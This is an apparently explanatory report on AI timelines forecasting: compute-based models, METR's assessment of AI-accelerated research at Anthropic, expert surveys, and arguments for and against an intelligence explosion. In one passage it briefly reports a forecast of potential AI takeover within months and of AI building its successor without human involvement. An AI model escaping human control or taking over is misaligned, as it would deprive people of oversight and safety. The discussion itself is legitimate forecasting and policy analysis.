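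Older models gave later dates and made larger errors. Cotra's 2020 report estimated the compute needed to train an AI comparable to a human brain, and gave a median of 2050 for AI that transforms the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model added feedback from automated research and gave 2040 for AGI. According to a retrospective quoted in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, both were close on spending and chip prices but assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when the actual figure was about 200%. A tenfold gain takes almost nine years at 30% a year and about two years at 200%. With recent data, Davidson's model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

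This record shows that forecasters can predict investment and chips better than they predict software progress or how much AI helps research. The last two are also the hardest to measure, and they determine how strongly AI progress speeds up further AI progress.

### What drives the date

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that a much simpler version of the AI Futures Model led to fairly similar conclusions. The simpler model's date for 99% automation was latest when METR assumed that software improvements quickly get harder to find, or that AI takes over research tasks slowly as effective compute grows. METR considered both the speed of algorithmic progress and the link between effective compute and automation highly uncertain.

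The simpler model gives a later forecast, with AI doing 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. It also predicted that if compute and algorithms kept growing at current rates, research output would be 300 to 3,000 times as high by 2035, even if AI never completely automated the last tasks. But METR published the model in February 2026, before the evidence from Anthropic, and anyone who accepts a present pace of 1.7 would have to move the date earlier.

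Some inputs to the AI Futures Model rest on data, such as past growth in compute and time horizons. Others are mostly judgement, such as the speed at which research taste improves with effective compute. Lifland set this speed at 2.3 in the model's units, Halstead at 2.69 and Kokotajlo at 3. They based their estimates partly on how quickly AI had passed through the human range in other skills, but AI may not acquire research taste at the same speed.

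Another uncertain input is how useful it is to run many AI researchers at once. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* describes a July 2026 report that found that limits on parallel work could delay a singularity even after automation had produced millions of virtual researchers. Kokotajlo has said that the AI Futures Model needs more work on this point, because it treats experiment compute as the bottleneck rather than the number of steps researchers must take in sequence. In August, Halstead allowed for such delays by giving a 25% chance that going from AC to TED-AI would take at least six months, however fast the simulation ran.

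The step from SAR to superintelligence is the least tested part of the forecast. The AI Futures Project describes its conversion from research ability to general ability as very rough. Tadepalli points out that METR's assessment provides no evidence about this step, because the assessment concerns only AI research. An AI that excels at improving training code might still lack data on medicine, management or law, where performance is also harder to score automatically. Better learning methods might overcome the shortage, and an SAR would be well suited to looking for them. But if collecting the data takes years of real-world experience, an SAR could arrive in 2027 and superintelligence much later.

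## Expert judgement: surveys, prediction markets and named forecasters

Forecasting models leave out whatever their makers can't measure, such as how long a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would need to master medicine or law. People who forecast by judgement can allow for such things, but nobody can check how much weight they give each one. Some named forecasters now think an intelligence explosion could begin within months, while others expect none. Many revised their dates in November 2026 in response to the same METR report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached those dates independently.

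### Surveys and expert panels

The best-known survey, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2023, gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) puts the survey's sample at 2,778 researchers. A year earlier, before ChatGPT's release, the median answer to the same question was 2060. That 13-year change is much smaller than the 69-year gap between the median answers to the survey's two wordings.

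The survey also asked about an argument much like Good's, that if AI does nearly all research, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. A majority gave this argument at least an even chance of being broadly correct. But the question was conditional on AI already doing nearly all research, so someone could think an intelligence explosion likely and still not expect it before the 2050s.

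Experts on newer panels forecast more concrete events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes results from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. In 2025, the median expert thought that AI would be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. That is a large effect, but far smaller than one would expect from superintelligence in 2027.

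The experts disagreed widely about whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at about 81% or more, and another quarter at about 30% or less. AI solved one of the problems in October 2026, an outcome 2.7 times as likely on the higher estimate as on the lower one. This is a reason to trust the panel's optimists somewhat more, but a single event can't show who is right about AI research.

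Forecasting platforms can react faster than surveys. Metaculus users continually update their predictions of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, and the platform combines them. But the question needs a rule for deciding when AGI has arrived, and a system could satisfy that rule without being superintelligent. Markets where people bet money have a further problem with distant events, because at 5% interest, a contract that is certain to pay a dollar in four years is worth only 82 cents today. A trader who expects superintelligence to upend the economy may also care little about the payout.

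### Interviews with 25 researchers

Interviews show more of experts' reasoning. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

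Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding, then handles parts of research under human direction, and finally runs whole research cycles alone. They disagreed about what happens next and when. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers.

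The definitions made agreement easier. Field and colleagues asked about AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing leading models, while an earlier definition by Daniel Eth required AI that could replace any remote research worker at a company developing these models. On METR's evidence, AI had already met the looser definition by October 2026, so agreement that such AI was coming is weak evidence about full automation. The definition of an intelligence explosion was also ambiguous. It described each generation of AI arriving faster than the last, which is acceleration, but called the result exponential growth, which requires only a constant percentage growth rate.

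Answers about secrecy also varied with the question. Seventeen participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep advanced research systems for internal use. But of the 20 who gave a clear view on whether companies would release such models, only half expected them to stay internal, while a fifth expected public release and the rest thought it would depend on the company or on government action.

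In ten interviews, participants gave limited compute as a reason to keep models internal, because chips that serve customers can't be used for research. One participant suggested that $100,000 of compute might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. In just as many interviews, participants gave the need for revenue as a reason to release models. Keeping its best AI internal lets a company use more of its current chips for research, but may make it harder to pay for new ones.

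### Forecasts after METR's report

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, made one of the largest revisions. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects it by 2030 and plausibly in 2027. The essay defines superintelligence as AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, which is closer to a Top-Expert-Dominating AI than to AI far better than any human.

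The main argument is an analogy with mathematics. In 2023 AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later it solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. AI has improved fastest where a computer can check the answers. AI research is similar because companies mostly want to know whether a new recipe trains better models. They can measure that, and they don't need a deep theory of why the recipe works. Patel adds that many advances combine existing ideas. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas has argued to him that people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier.

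Patel also cites records from Anthropic, which reported that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work by August, up from under 1% in February. The measure is loose, but that is still a large change in six months.

The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. The analogy is weaker when it comes to checking results. A proof checker needs little compute, so AI can practise on thousands of problems. Checking a new training method takes an experiment, and the most important experiments may need a large share of a company's chips.

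Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects very rapid progress very soon and a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Christiano wants companies to pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. His warning does not translate directly into a date for superintelligence, because a takeover depends on how well people control AI as well as on how capable it is.

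Mowshowitz draws a more cautious conclusion from much the same evidence. He puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 a little below 50%, whereas the AI Futures Project considers it likely. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to an SAR had arrived by the end of 2028 without a deliberate slowdown. He thinks it is clearly a mistake to ignore the possibility of superintelligence in 2027, but worries that some people now treat it as the baseline.

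### Company leaders

Based on interviews in 2025, *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* lists Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as forecasting AGI in 2026 or 2027. According to *What does "recursive self-improvement" mean for the technology?*, Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, sees a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to create its own successor with no human involvement.

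| Forecaster | Milestone | Date or probability | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly 2027 | AI research has checkable goals, like mathematics |
| Christiano | Potential AI takeover | Within 6–12 months of November 2026 | Rapid progress with inadequate alignment and security |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | Under 50% in 2027, likely by the end of 2028 | Companies' reports of faster research, with allowance for noise |
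| Clark | AI that creates its own successor unaided | 60% by the end of 2028 | AI already works at the frontier of science, sometimes alone |
| Amodei | AGI | 2026–2027 | Continued rapid growth in capabilities |

Anthropic is about to sell shares to the public, so Clark and Amodei have a large financial interest in these forecasts. In October Clark spoke at the annual meeting of the International Monetary Fund, and in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026) he introduces the speech by saying that the early stages of the singularity are evident. He also acknowledges a conflict of roles, describing himself as both a narrator of events in AI and one of the people causing them.

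The same people also issue warnings that could cost their companies money. Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote Chan and colleagues' September paper with academics including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that they urged governments to act. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School, quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, saw some marketing in Anthropic's account of AI-driven research, and also "a lot of very sincere beliefs". Sincerity doesn't remove the bias, because people who expect AI to advance quickly are more likely to join or found an AI company.

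### Naam: a loop that is too weak

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims that people often treat as one: that AI will soon automate most AI research and speed it up dramatically, that superintelligence will quickly follow, and that superintelligence will transform the world soon afterwards. The leading sceptics dispute different claims among these three.

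The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he argues that this feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong to sustain itself without people, let alone run away.

The case has four parts. First, OpenAI's models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than coding benchmarks would suggest. Second, research output grows much more slowly than AI use. At OpenAI, token use per researcher grew 124-fold, but experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold, or about 7% for each doubling of tokens. Third, steady progress takes exponentially more compute and money, and Anthropic has said that better AI was key to maintaining its pace. Fourth, Naam put such measurements into Cunningham and colleagues' economic model of the loop and found the feedback too weak.

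A simplified equation shows what a weak loop would mean:

growth = x / (1 − g)

Here x is the growth that more chips and staff would produce without AI's help, and g is the strength of the loop, or how much further progress each unit of progress brings. The loop can sustain itself if g reaches 1. If it would have to be five to ten times as strong to do so, g is 0.1 to 0.2, and AI's help makes progress only 11–25% faster.

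METR's November assessment suggests a stronger loop. If AI alone raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.8 times its earlier pace, g would be about 0.44, less than half the value of 1 needed for a runaway. Across the range that METR would not find surprising, g would run from about 0.17 to 0.62. The low end of that range is compatible with Naam's estimate, but METR's central figure is not. However, the equation assumes the loop has settled into a steady pace, so it would give a g below 1 even if a runaway had just begun.

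The token figures may also reflect a shortage of chips more than a weakness of AI labour. If researchers had little more compute for experiments than before, they couldn't have run many more, however good their AI was. The figures also don't measure whether the experiments got better. AI could help researchers choose more useful experiments, or combine several into one, without raising the number they run.

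The economic model is another reason for caution. In a July research note for METR (2026), two of the model's nine authors described their estimates of its parameters as "very loose" and a first draft. They listed several possible bottlenecks but did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Naam also calls the calibration tentative and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

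Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, reviews experiments with AI agents working in parallel. In these experiments, adding agents solves many problems faster, but the agents' ability to solve harder problems soon stops growing. Models that predict an intelligence explosion assume much larger gains from running more copies.

OpenAI's solution of the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow is the best counterexample so far. Observers widely credit a large swarm, reportedly of 10,000 agents. If all of them worked for the full 88 hours, they put in 880,000 agent-hours, or about a hundred years of work by one agent. But we don't know whether a single agent could have solved the problem in that time. If it could, the swarm added speed but not intelligence, which would be consistent with Naam's argument. The speed would still be useful for recursive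 self-improvement, except where each step has to wait for an experiment.

Both essays predate METR's assessment, which most directly contradicts Naam's claim that there was no sign of runaway acceleration, though a doubled pace is still not runaway acceleration. Naam's later criticism of METR's charts concerns a different measurement, the time horizon. In the October essay, Naam made predictions about newly released Anthropic data and explained what would change his mind, so his argument is easier to test than most.

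A version of the argument written after METR's report accepts that AI progress has sped up. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of this faster progress had cost more in research spending. They concluded that ideas were probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. The philosopher David Thorstad had already made the general complaint in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), arguing that the case for rapid self-improvement rests on growth assumptions with too little support. Company data now provide some of that support, but only for self-improvement that people still direct.

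### Lambert: friction in the loop

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks recursive self-improvement is real but that friction greatly weakens it. In *Lossy self-improvement*, written for Interconnects in early 2026, Lambert argues that an intelligence explosion requires a closed loop in which each model improves the next by more than the last, without losing efficiency. Lambert expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

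Lambert first argues that AI can automate only narrow parts of research. An agent can lower a model's loss on a test, but that does not always make the model more useful, and the best researchers make many ideas work together across many measures. He says that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training, the stage after pretraining, lies in gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other tasks. He remembers similar excitement about AutoML, software that searches for better model designs, but says it never changed his own job.

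The second is that adding parallel agents brings diminishing returns. A researcher can make good use of three or four agents. Some people can manage 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. The third is that people compete for chips and decide which bets to make. Lambert considers this a smaller problem, but doubts that companies would give AI billions of dollars' worth of compute for isolated experiments.

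*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) gives the strongest reply to the first point. Patel argues that researchers can track general progress with many measures that are hard to improve through narrow tricks, such as loss on unseen text, how quickly a model masters a new video game, and how many open mathematics problems it solves. Learning methods also tend to work beyond their original purpose. People designed the Transformer for translation, but it also turned out to be good at generating images.

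Better training data might still depend on human experts. To test this, Patel funded a study with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, that compared data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that data explained more of the progress in pretraining. Most of the improvement came from better filtering and from synthetic data, which machine learning researchers can produce without expertise in other fields. This is consistent with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that much of the gain came from the Transformer, which appeared in 2017, before the period Han studied. But the study covers public pretraining data, and Lambert is mostly concerned with what happens after pretraining.

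One reply to the second point is that AI could assign tasks to other agents. Lambert anticipates this and expects AI to run out of useful tasks too. The third point has weakened because companies now give AI research higher priority. The introduction to Naam's September essay quotes a report that the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown called this research the company's top priority by a wide margin, ahead of making models that sell.

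Lambert wrote before METR measured a doubled pace. A single doubling is consistent with lossy self-improvement, which predicts a large step in 2026 as companies apply AI throughout their work. Another doubling in 2027 without unusual growth in compute would be much harder to reconcile with linear progress. Lambert returned to the question on 2 December in an *Interconnects* podcast episode that includes predictions for RSI in 2027 (Lambert, 2026).

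### Narayanan and Kapoor: adoption and testing

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mainly dispute the third claim, that superintelligence would quickly transform the world. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between inventing AI methods, building products with them and getting people to use those products, each of which happens at its own pace. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

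They also argue that AI cannot learn everything from text and simulations. Developers of self-driving cars had to expand gradually on real roads, because each improvement depended on experience they could gather only at a safe pace. If many jobs are like this, better software cannot remove the delay.

The AI Futures Project replied that teenagers learn to drive within hours because people learn so efficiently from data, and that an AI that learned as efficiently would need far less real-world experience. This is a good argument about learning, although a teenager also has some sixteen years' experience of moving through the world. The argument is weaker when applied to testing, because learning faster would not reduce the driving needed to show that a system is safe. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a new system would have to drive about 300 million miles without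 one to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse.

The stronger reply is that AI research mostly avoids these delays. An AI company can use a new research system the day it finishes training, without waiting for customers or regulators, and mistakes usually waste chip time rather than endanger lives. Slow adoption could still slow the loop indirectly, by reducing the revenue that pays for chips or delaying experience in fields such as medicine. It would also delay the robots and factories that the chip loops need.

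METR's assessment came out over a year after Narayanan and Kapoor's essay but provides little evidence for or against it. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks inside one company, while the essay is mainly about the wider economy. Anthropic's models could improve twice as fast without hospitals and courts adopting them any faster.

### Shared evidence, definitions and revisions

Averaging many forecasts cancels out errors only if the errors are independent. Suppose 25 forecasters are each typically wrong by two years. If their errors are independent, their average will typically be off by about five months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it will be off by about 1.8 years, hardly better than one person's forecast. After November the correlation is probably high, because Patel, Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project all relied on METR's assessment. They also discuss the subject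 with one another. Thomas Larsen, a member of the AI Futures Project, helped Patel research and write his essay.

The respondents are not a random sample either. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and only 14% agreed to take part. Ten of the 25 participants were found through recommendations and professional contacts. Others came from workshops on self-improving AI or had written about intelligence explosions. This is a sensible way to find informed people, but it overrepresents those who take the idea seriously, whether they support it or not. Company researchers also see unreleased models, so their greater confidence may reflect better information, self-selection or both.

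Some disagreements disappear once people define their terms. Besides the loose and strict senses of recursive self-improvement, METR's note lists Lambert's definition, which requires faster-than-exponential growth. An AI could create its successor unaided in 2028, as Clark expects, and progress could still slow afterwards, as Naam expects. People who doubt that there will be an explosion need not think superintelligence is far off. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essays and is agnostic about an explosion, expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike either way.

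Most recent revisions have been towards earlier dates. A survey that Nick Bostrom cited in 2014 put human-level AI at around 2040–2050, so the 2023 median of 2047 was no earlier than experts had expected a decade before. Since then, named forecasters have revised their dates much faster. Patel cut his estimate from most of a decade to at most about four years within months. A forecaster who makes full use of the evidence should not be able to predict the direction of the next revision, so several revisions in the same direction suggest that people have reacted too slowly. Mowshowitz complains that many should have revised their dates months before METR's report.

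The AI Futures Project pushed its forecast dates later by years in December 2025 after correcting its model, then moved them earlier again in 2026 when new measurements came in. Since revisions can go in either direction, past shifts toward earlier dates don't by themselves justify subtracting another year or two in advance.
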